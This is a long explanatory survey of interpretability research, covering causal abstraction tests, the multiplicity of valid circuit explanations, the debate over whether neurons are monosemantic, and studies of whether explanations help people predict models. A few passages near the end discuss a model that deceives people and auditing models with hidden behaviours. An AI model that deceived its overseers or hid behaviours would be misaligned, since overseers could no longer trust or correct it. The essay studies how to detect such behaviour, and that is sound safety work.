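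In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out one step of a shared method, rather than separate algorithms. They say that the neurons at each frequency narrow the answer down to a set of candidates, and that the network as a whole picks the candidate that all the sets share. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3, and 3 when divided by 5, must be 8. The table above shows an approximate version, since each frequency allows several candidates and only 37 does well on both.

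Both descriptions can be right because they describe the network at different levels of detail. To explain which sums produce the least certain outputs, we need to know whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm, but we don't need to know this to explain why a handful of frequencies is enough. Explanations that contradict each other at the same level of detail are a more serious problem.

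### Testing an explanation by swapping parts

Researchers often use a framework called causal abstraction to test whether a network really follows a proposed algorithm. They change intermediate steps in both the network and the algorithm, then compare how the two respond.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give the example of an algorithm that takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. One intermediate variable, B₁, records whether the first two inputs are equal, and another, B₂, does the same for the last two. The algorithm outputs "yes" if B₁ and B₂ have the same value.

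They match this with a network that has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. The first two neurons in the first hidden layer compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). If x₁ and x₂ are equal, both neurons give 0, and if they differ, one neuron gives 1. B₁ therefore corresponds to whether these two neurons have the same value. The other two neurons in that layer correspond to B₂ in the same way. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

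To test the match, researchers first run the algorithm on 0, 0, 1, 0. The first pair is equal and the second isn't, so the answer is "no". They then rerun it on the same input, but give B₂ the value it would have for 0, 0, 1, 1, where the second pair is equal. The answer changes to "yes". They make the corresponding swap in the network by copying the activations of the third and fourth neurons from a run on the second input into a run on the first. The network's answer also changes to "yes", so it has passed one test. This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention, and unlike a probe, it tests what the network does with the information. The share of swaps on which the network and algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

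Most trained networks don't store each variable in its own set of neurons, so researchers first recode a layer's activations with a reversible function called an alignment map. They then swap some of the recoded values, undo the recoding and run the rest of the network. A method called distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find the map that makes the network's outputs match the algorithm's most often.

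### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can pass tests like these. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. One of several ways to compute XOR is to work out "a or b" and "a and b", then answer 1 if only the first is true. Another is to work out "a and not b" and "b and not a", then answer 1 if either is true. Both methods always give the same answer, but through different intermediate steps.

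The network was small enough to search almost exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that still computed XOR when the rest of the network was deleted, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with the neurons feeding into it. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that matched them. This gave 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

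Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons carry out the same algorithm. XOR also has just four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so there are few cases in which a wrong explanation could fail. When the researchers trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. And like the fix in Lipton's boxing match, a circuit that can compute XOR on its own could be enough to produce the result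 even if the whole network relies on a different one.

Some evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond toy tasks. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so if the full network has one working circuit, it has at least 3,209. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that there can be more than one alignment between a network and an algorithm.

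### When the mapping does the work

Alignment maps can cause a further problem, as a second example from Geiger and colleagues helps to show. A circuit for the same four-input task first computes D₁, whether the first two inputs are equal, and then computes the final answer, D₂, in a single step from all four inputs. Nothing in this circuit represents whether the last two inputs are equal. But you can reversibly recode the pair (D₁, D₂) as (D₁, whether D₁ equals D₂). The second part of the new pair is true exactly when the last two inputs are equal. Under the new labels, the circuit has the same steps as the original algorithm, although the comparison of D₁ with D₂ takes place in the relabelling.

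Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this can go. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
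- The network has enough neurons, suitably ordered, to line up with the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, each layer still contains the whole input, so a powerful enough map can itself carry out the algorithm by identifying the input, accounting for the swap and choosing activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm specifies.

The proof shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find them by training. In one experiment, a small network judged whether two pairs of vectors were both equal or both unequal, much like the task above. With linear maps, which can only do things like rotate the space of activations, the match to two of the candidate algorithms was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, which removed a difference that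 had seemed to show where the network stores its intermediate results. The most complex map reached over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

A second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models read about two people, such as Juana and Kristi, who find a mango, and then had to complete a sentence in which Kristi gives it to someone. The candidate algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks the other person. Only the models with 160 million weights or more learned to do the task. But with a non-linear map, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy. These models had random weights and couldn't do the task, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model uses the algorithm.

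Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what makes a physical object a computer. As Geiger and colleagues recount, early answers required only some mapping from the object's states to a program's states, which critics said was far too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers proposed that the object's parts must also affect one another in the way the program's parts do. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise, but the theorem shows that the requirement is still too easy to satisfy if any recoding of the activations can count as a part.

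### Restricting the maps

An obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. In the experiment with the 410-million-weight Pythia model, the non-linear map scored nearly 100% from the start of training. The linear map's score rose roughly along with the model's ability, as one would expect if the map were detecting something the model had learned.

Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the linear result is more informative, but admit that they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so these maps may also learn part of the task themselves. Growing evidence also suggests that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which a linear map could miss. Researchers who allow only linear maps are therefore assuming that the information they're looking for is stored linearly, which they would like their experiments to establish.

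Linear maps can also be wrong. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. But an alignment map can combine this neuron with the direction in the activations that controls the verb. If a researcher then copies the combined value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, the activations also shift along the verb direction, which can change "is" to "are". The experiment would wrongly suggest that the model chooses the verb by gender.

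Sutter and colleagues report finding such "parasite features" in real models, on verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing the swapping test is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be faithful.

Testing the map on unfamiliar examples may be more useful than limiting its form. In the mango experiment, the non-linear map worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names that hadn't appeared in its training data. If it had found the model's own way of tracking names, it should have worked on those too. This test doesn't require deciding beforehand whether the model stores names linearly, though someone has to think of a suitable kind of unfamiliar example. It might also miss the gender neuron, which would respond to new men and women as reliably as to familiar ones.

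### Choosing the better explanation

Scientists often face several theories that fit their data, and they don't treat them as equal. Thomas Kuhn listed five virtues that guide the choice: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness in suggesting new research. A companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi applies lists like this to interpretability. For instance, an explanation of modular addition that covers many kinds of network has a broader scope than one that covers a single model.

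Simplicity seems the most promising criterion for ruling out the extra explanations, but in the XOR experiments it wasn't enough to single one out. Méloux and colleagues also ask why a researcher should dismiss a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron than another.

Simplicity works better against the unrestricted maps, if the map counts as part of the explanation. A two-line algorithm is not a short account of an untrained language model if translating between them takes an eight-layer network. Wilkenfeld's measure of total length is one way to compare such explanations, but researchers would still have to decide how much extra length a gain in accuracy is worth. Researchers who used probes argued for years about the same trade-off, and Sutter and colleagues note that they never settled it.

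### Explanations for a purpose

Some philosophers think the search for a single account is a mistake. Williams and colleagues criticise the assumption of the "One True Decomposition". When researchers train sparse autoencoders of different sizes on one model, a feature from the smaller autoencoder often splits into several narrower ones in the larger. Many researchers see this as a sign that they haven't found the true features yet. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of these is the real level. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps researchers understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

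Rabiza (2024) similarly says in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that where an explanation stops depends on practical interests. A mechanism's parts usually have mechanisms of their own, and researchers stop at parts their field regards as unproblematic. Someone explaining the clock method can take multiplication for granted, but a chip designer has to work out how the hardware does it.

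Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe in a single ur-explanation, but they agree that the best explanation depends on who wants it and why. They call explanations *value-laden* because the user's goals determine how precise an explanation needs to be. A safety guarantee requires more precision than a rough attempt at steering. They quote a maxim from the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." Nora Belrose, another researcher, pointed out to them that one must also choose how to measure precision.

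Some researchers call explanations *theory-laden* because every method builds in assumptions. A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that only a few features are active at a time and that they combine linearly. If either assumption is wrong for some model, the autoencoder will still produce a list of features.

The two halves of their view are compatible if the explanations are simplifications of one underlying account. Clock and pizza fit this well, since the description in terms of shared candidates leaves out details that the other two include. Many of the XOR explanations don't. If a neuron computes "a or b" in one explanation and "a without b" in another, neither explanation is a simplified version of the other, and a difference in purpose doesn't make both true.

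Méloux and colleagues point out that a user may not care which of two explanations they have if both predict what a network will do and show how to change it. They give the example of classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different quantities but make identical predictions. They think this attitude can also settle a dispute about distributed alignment search. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues objected that its swaps can activate "dormant" pathways, which play no part in the network's normal operation, so that the resulting explanation misdescribes how the network works. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues answered, among other things, that the explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the network.

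That answer is good enough for steering a model on inputs like those already tested, but it is a much weaker basis for predicting how the model will behave in an unfamiliar situation. Explanations that have given the same predictions on every test so far may give different ones there, and a pathway that was inactive during the tests may become active.

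## Does knowing what each part represents amount to understanding the whole?

Most explanations of a large network start by labelling its parts. One neuron might respond to French text and another to the fronts of cars. Many researchers came to doubt that single neurons were the right parts to label. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence and that people can recognise what most neurons do. Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, helped produce some of the evidence he now rejects.

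If he is right, researchers could eventually label almost every neuron in a large model. They might still not understand the model, because they can't learn from the labels alone how the parts work together.

### What it takes for a part to represent something

To label a neuron "French" is to claim that it represents something. Jacqueline Harding, one of the philosophers who worked on causal abstraction, set out three criteria for such claims in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). A part of a network represents a property of the input if:

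- its activations carry information about the property
- the network uses that information to do its task
- the activations can misrepresent the property, so that the network behaves as if the input were different.

A probe can show that a network's activations contain a piece of information. To test whether the network uses it, researchers can remove it and see whether the network does worse. To test for misrepresentation, they can change the activations to represent a singular subject as plural and see whether the model then writes "are" instead of "is". The gender neuron that Sutter and colleagues imagined carries information but would fail the other two tests because it has no outgoing connections.

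Requiring that a representation can be wrong affects which label is right. Suppose a neuron fires for dogs and sometimes for foxes. Firing for a fox is a mistake if the neuron represents dogs, but not if it represents "dog or fox". A list of the pictures that make it fire fits both labels, so a researcher also has to find out what the rest of the network does when it fires.

### Why neurons looked like the wrong parts

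*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) studied Inception v1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. One neuron fired both for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more features than neurons stores the features in overlapping combinations of neurons.

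Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts. In one version of this, each concept is a direction on a circle: dog at 0°, apple at 72°, heart at 144°, boat at 216° and violin at 288°. For a concept at angle θ, the first neuron takes the value cos θ and the second takes sin θ. To check whether a concept is present, the next layer calculates

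reading = (first neuron × cos θ) + (second neuron × sin θ)

| In the picture | Dog reading | Apple reading | Heart reading | Boat reading | Violin reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Dog and heart | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If the next layer ignores every reading below 0.5, it recognises a dog correctly but mistakes a dog and a heart together for an apple. The scheme works only if the concepts rarely occur together, which is plausible for most pairs.

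Neither neuron has a sensible label here. The first is positive for dogs, apples and violins only because of where they happen to be on the circle, and a different arrangement would have worked just as well. If real networks are like this, researchers have to separate the concepts, using tools such as sparse autoencoders, before they can label anything.

Early attempts to label neurons directly seemed to confirm this. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe each neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 307,200 neurons, based on passages that activated it. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on further text from the description alone. The predictions for only about 1.7% of neurons had a correlation with the real activations of 0.7 or better, enough to explain about half of the variation. In the same year, researchers at Anthropic rated the interpretability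 of neurons in a small one-layer model. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

### Cats, cars and V shapes

Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

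The neuron's exact label matters under Harding's third criterion. Firing at the corner of a pool table is correct if the neuron represents V shapes, but a mistake if it represents cats and cars. The pictures that activate the neuron can't show which label is right without evidence about how later layers use its output.

Cammarata does consider how the network uses information when he discusses the circuit that originally introduced superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. He and Olah thought this was how the network stored the feature until later neurons read it back out. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination. In Harding's terms, the information about cars was there, but the network didn't use it in the way they had supposed.

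Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron in training comes to respond to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then the full phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another fired mostly on "pr", but also on some scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words, as thezvi recounts in *I Can See Everything*, a review of the essay and the reactions to it.

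Cammarata's best evidence is probably his retraining experiments. Almost none of the neurons in Inception v1's last layer were easy to interpret. He added later improvements to the design, kept the training data and model size the same, and judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small versions, he found neurons for broader concepts rather than the mixtures of unrelated things one would expect from superposition. For example, a small network had one neuron for cars where a larger one had several for different kinds of car. This is good evidence about one family of image networks, although it depends on his own judgement of what is easy to interpret.

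### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with about 32 billion weights. He estimates that roughly 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7% have two related jobs. He cannot yet explain 2–4% of them.

thezvi warns that this figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023. The two figures come from different models, and Cammarata had better tools for the second. The 2023 project tested whether a description could predict a neuron's activations, while the new audit tests whether the activations have one main job. The unit also changed from neurons to poles. A neuron in a model like Qwen3 can take large negative values as well as positive ones, and each sign counts as a pole. A neuron that responded to ships with positive values and to invoices with negative ones could count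 as two poles with one job each.

Cammarata also re-examined GPT-2 XL and estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have just one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. So most of the rise since 2023 came from the new tools and the new standard rather than from newer models, but the two percentages aren't enough to separate the effect of the tools from that of the standard.

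Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The "iy" neuron shows why he might think so. Its branches are related, but someone who knew only the label "iy" wouldn't expect the neuron to fire on "do it yourself". By Wilkenfeld's measure of understanding, the description has to list the branches, which makes it longer.

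Cammarata anticipates some of this in the essay. He says the percentage depends on how many weak activations you include and what you count as one thing, and that he gave a percentage mainly because early reviewers felt unanchored without one. He thinks it matters more *why* several things share a neuron, and that a neuron with two or three meanings is best treated as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. This is a fair reply to the superposition hypothesis, under which there would often be no reason why those things share a neuron. It is a weaker reply to Nanda, because a person who looks long enough at any collection of examples may come up with something they share, so a proposed meaning also has to predict new cases.

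Part of the disagreement may come from looking only at what makes a neuron fire. In current language models, a neuron also has an output: it adds a fixed pattern, scaled by its activation, to a running total that later layers take as input. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied these outputs. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions look unrelated, but both answers contain "John" (the tool is John the Ripper), and the neuron pushes the model towards that word in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

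### Do the labels predict anything?

The technical paper that Cammarata promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, appeared on 10 November 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, study another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rather than repeating the original audit. They group a neuron's activations by what the neuron does in a circuit, based on which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They find that most neurons have either a single role or one that matters far more than the rest, although they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

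AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the team tested these in three ways. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even a vague description such as "American places" would do well for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. In a harder test, the team removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions also helped the team write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Together, these results are good evidence that the descriptions apply beyond the examples used to write them.

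The descriptions work best for strong activations, in roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range. Tigges and colleagues argue that weaker activations matter little. Their model is a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few groups of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the model's average error rose by only 2.9%.

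*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) examines whether this holds for other models. It measures how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to stay within the same 2.9%. Larger models usually needed a smaller share of their neurons. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The paper also points out that Goodfire's figure leaves out one group of neurons that is always on. With that group included, the model needs about 12% of its active neurons. inneratom-ai's test of the 90% claim itself is still to come.

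Even if all 286,000 neurons had perfect labels, reading them at one per second would take about ten working days for a single token. A person would have to group or summarise the labels to use them, which would require knowing how the neurons work together.

### What the labels leave out

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*). This figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be true, because a neuron can have a recognisable meaning and still play a part in many calculations that nobody has worked out.

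A pair of labelled neurons is enough to show the gap. Say that A is 1 when a text is in French and B is 1 when it asks for a password, and that both are 0 otherwise. A third neuron fires if

A + B − 1.5 > 0

It fires only for French texts that ask for a password. If the constant is changed from 1.5 to 0.5, it fires for any text that is French or asks for a password. The labels on A and B are the same in both cases.

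Nanda illustrated this with a neuron that recognises pointed objects, which could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. The example is deliberately silly, but checking every combination is impractical. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, not counting groups of three or more. Nanda's scepticism also reflects his priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he wrote with Lewis Smith and six others, announced his team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving particular safety problems directly.

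Cammarata expects labels to make the larger problem easier. He compares interpretability to a crossword, where each answer limits what the others can be, and suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding just the parts that worry people. The weights do rule out many combinations of labels, since they determine how strongly each neuron drives the next. He also claims that studying neurons this way might be most of what the field needs, though he marks this as highly speculative. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. The crossword comparison is reasonable, but a crossword's answers are designed to fit together, and the published evidence for the comparison so far covers only single neurons and selected circuits.

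### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that people already understand, the MOS 6502 chip used in early Apple and Atari machines. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

Jonas and Kording removed the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study damage to parts of the brain. For nearly half of the transistors, removal changed nothing, and for nearly half, it stopped all three games. The rest included some that were necessary for only one game. A researcher could wrongly conclude that one of these was specific to Donkey Kong, when it actually does a low-level job, such as helping to add two numbers. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the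 most recently displayed pixel, although those transistors had no direct role in setting it.

Engineers explain the chip as registers that hold numbers, a unit that does arithmetic and a decoder that reads instructions, which together fetch and carry out one instruction after another. Jonas and Kording had complete data and could intervene on the chip as they liked, but none of the methods they tried recovered this organisation.

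The comparison with neural networks has limits. The chip's designers never meant any transistor to stand for something in a game, whereas training adjusts every neuron in response to the data, so neurons are more likely than transistors to match things in the world. Tigges and colleagues also tested whether their labels predict when a neuron fires. The label "Donkey Kong" would presumably fail that test, because the transistor switches on and off in the other games too.

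Labelling some parts correctly requires already knowing how the system is organised. No one could correctly label a transistor "carries the one", for example, without first knowing that it belongs to an adder. The same may be true of a neuron labelled "Titanic", if what matters is the step it performs in a calculation that also handles other ships or disasters.

### Organisation and safety

Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that safety requires an account of how a system's parts are organised. They criticise "divide-and-conquer" research, which uses separate methods to explain different aspects of a system without showing how it works as a whole. They don't object to labelling parts, but they recommend combining several methods, as biologists do when they study a cell or an organ, to find out what the parts are, what each does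 and how they interact. The circuit tracing that Tigges and colleagues do is a step in this direction.

Labels are already useful for some safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though less well than classifiers trained for the job, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. In Part 1, Shone and Dunlap found that a researcher usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represent something related to the fact, so labels help the researcher find them. But after changing three of them, the researcher can't tell from the labels whether a fourth will still supply the answer.

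This limits what a safety team can conclude from a list of labels. The team may find a neuron that contributes to deception and show that the model uses it. But to show that the model has no other way to deceive people, the team would also need to know what the remaining neurons can do in combination. The behaviour that most worries people may also appear only in unusual situations, where a label that is accurate for ordinary text may not apply. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that much of the original case for interpretability research was to explain and anticipate behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

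## Do explanations made for people improve their grasp of a model?

Tigges and colleagues tested their neuron labels by having another AI model read them. To test whether explanations help people, researchers usually show people explanations of a model's decisions and ask them to predict what the model will do on other inputs. They then compare these predictions with ones people made without explanations.

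### Predicting the model

These experiments measure simulatability. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist, used the word in 2016 for a property of the model itself. A model is simulatable in his sense if a person can take in the whole of it and work through its calculations in a reasonable time. The digit network, with its 26,432 weights, is not. In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed using simulation to test explanations. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the model's output for an altered version of the input.

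People can do well on such tests without learning anything about the model. One of the networks that Hase and Bansal used predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and is right 83% of the time. A participant who knew everyone's real income, but nothing about the network, would therefore predict 83% of its answers correctly. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose their test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. An explanation can also give away the model's answer. LIME, for example, reports a predicted probability, so in the forward test they asked participants about different cases from the ones they had explained.

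### A clear model of apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a simple model that multiplied each fact about an apartment by a fixed number and added up the results. Some participants had a model that used two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one that used eight. Within each group, half saw the multipliers and half saw only the predictions. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for all but one of the apartments, so differences in behaviour came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

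In the first experiment, participants guessed each of the model's predictions before seeing it. People who could see the two-fact model's multipliers ($350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot) guessed more accurately than the other groups. The published statistics imply an advantage of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large effect. People who saw all eight multipliers did worst, even compared with people who saw none.

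Being able to predict the model didn't help people use it. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to copy it. But participants who saw the clear two-fact model followed it no more closely than those who saw the eight-fact model without its multipliers.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and doesn't account for the odd layout, so its price was far too high. People who could see the multipliers corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The effect was small, at about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and a third in the second, which used lower prices.

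Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth it came back, except among people who read a warning that the apartment was unusual. People without the multipliers may also have benefited from a mistake. They seem to have assumed that the model would account for the strange layout, so they guessed a lower prediction than it made, which may have pulled their own estimate down.

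The researchers found the multipliers very useful. They designed the three-bathroom apartment by examining the model to see where it would go wrong. Seeing the model's mechanism helped people looking for errors but hindered people trying to price an apartment.

### Which explanations help?

Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation, using the income network and another that judges whether a film review is positive. The participants, 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 answers. Each student predicted a network's outputs without explanations, then predicted the same outputs again with explanations.

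Only two results were clearly positive. LIME raised accuracy on the income task by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20), from an average of about 71%. A method that shows the most similar known example raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (about 1 to 18), from about 63%. Both estimates are rough, and Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons, of which about one would pass the usual threshold by chance. But with so few students, they could also easily have missed some real improvements.

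One of their film reviews shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. A method called Anchor, which looks for words that are enough to determine the network's answer, picked out "bittersweet". The altered review began "A teary film" and had two other words changed, and the network rated it negative. Students could not have predicted this from the explanation, because it covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet".

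Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that students who answer the same questions twice may improve through practice. Practice would make explanations look more helpful than they are, so it can't be why most of them helped so little. Colin and colleagues avoided the problem by using separate groups of people. They recruited 1,150 participants online and tested heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision. Participants studied images alongside the network's answers, and some also saw heatmaps. They all then predicted the network's answers to new images without heatmaps.

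The first network was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. After three rounds of training, people who had seen no heatmaps correctly predicted 63% of its answers, while those shown heatmaps from Grad-CAM, the best method, predicted 84%. A second network classified leaves from two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart. Three of the six heatmap methods helped people predict its answers, but the gains were smaller. SmoothGrad, for example, raised people's final accuracy from 79% to 86%. The third network often confused two species of fox, and none of the methods helped people predict when it would.

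Heatmaps show which parts of an image influence a network's output, but not which features of those parts matter. A person who sees the snow highlighted can guess the rule, but someone who sees a fox's ears highlighted still doesn't know whether the ears' shape, size or colour matters. Colin and colleagues found some support for this explanation, since heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike.

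They also compared usefulness with a standard automatic measure of faithfulness, which is how far the network's score falls when the pixels a heatmap ranks highest are removed. The heatmaps that did best on this measure were, if anything, less useful to people. A heatmap can therefore be accurate about which pixels mattered without giving a person a rule they can apply to the next image.

### When language models explain themselves

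A language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences, which should be easier to use than a heatmap. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether such explanations helped 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers. The volunteers saw its answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

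The volunteers' comments suggest that they did well when an explanation stated a criterion that also settled the second question, but that a convincing detail sometimes misled them. One volunteer had correctly predicted an answer about police officers, but changed the prediction after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to AI models, and the explanations seemed to help the models far more than the volunteers. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. The comparison isn't exact, because the models could decline to answer if they judged the information insufficient, whereas the volunteers had to guess. On the questions that both answered, the model's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, so an AI predictor is a poor substitute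 for a person.

This matters because most of the recent evidence comes from AI predictors. In the largest of these studies, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 language models to make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted each decision for a case that differed in one or two details. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieved:

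gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, or a third. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Most of the gain didn't depend on a model having special knowledge of itself. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 36% with the models' own explanations and 32% with explanations by unrelated models that had given the same answer.

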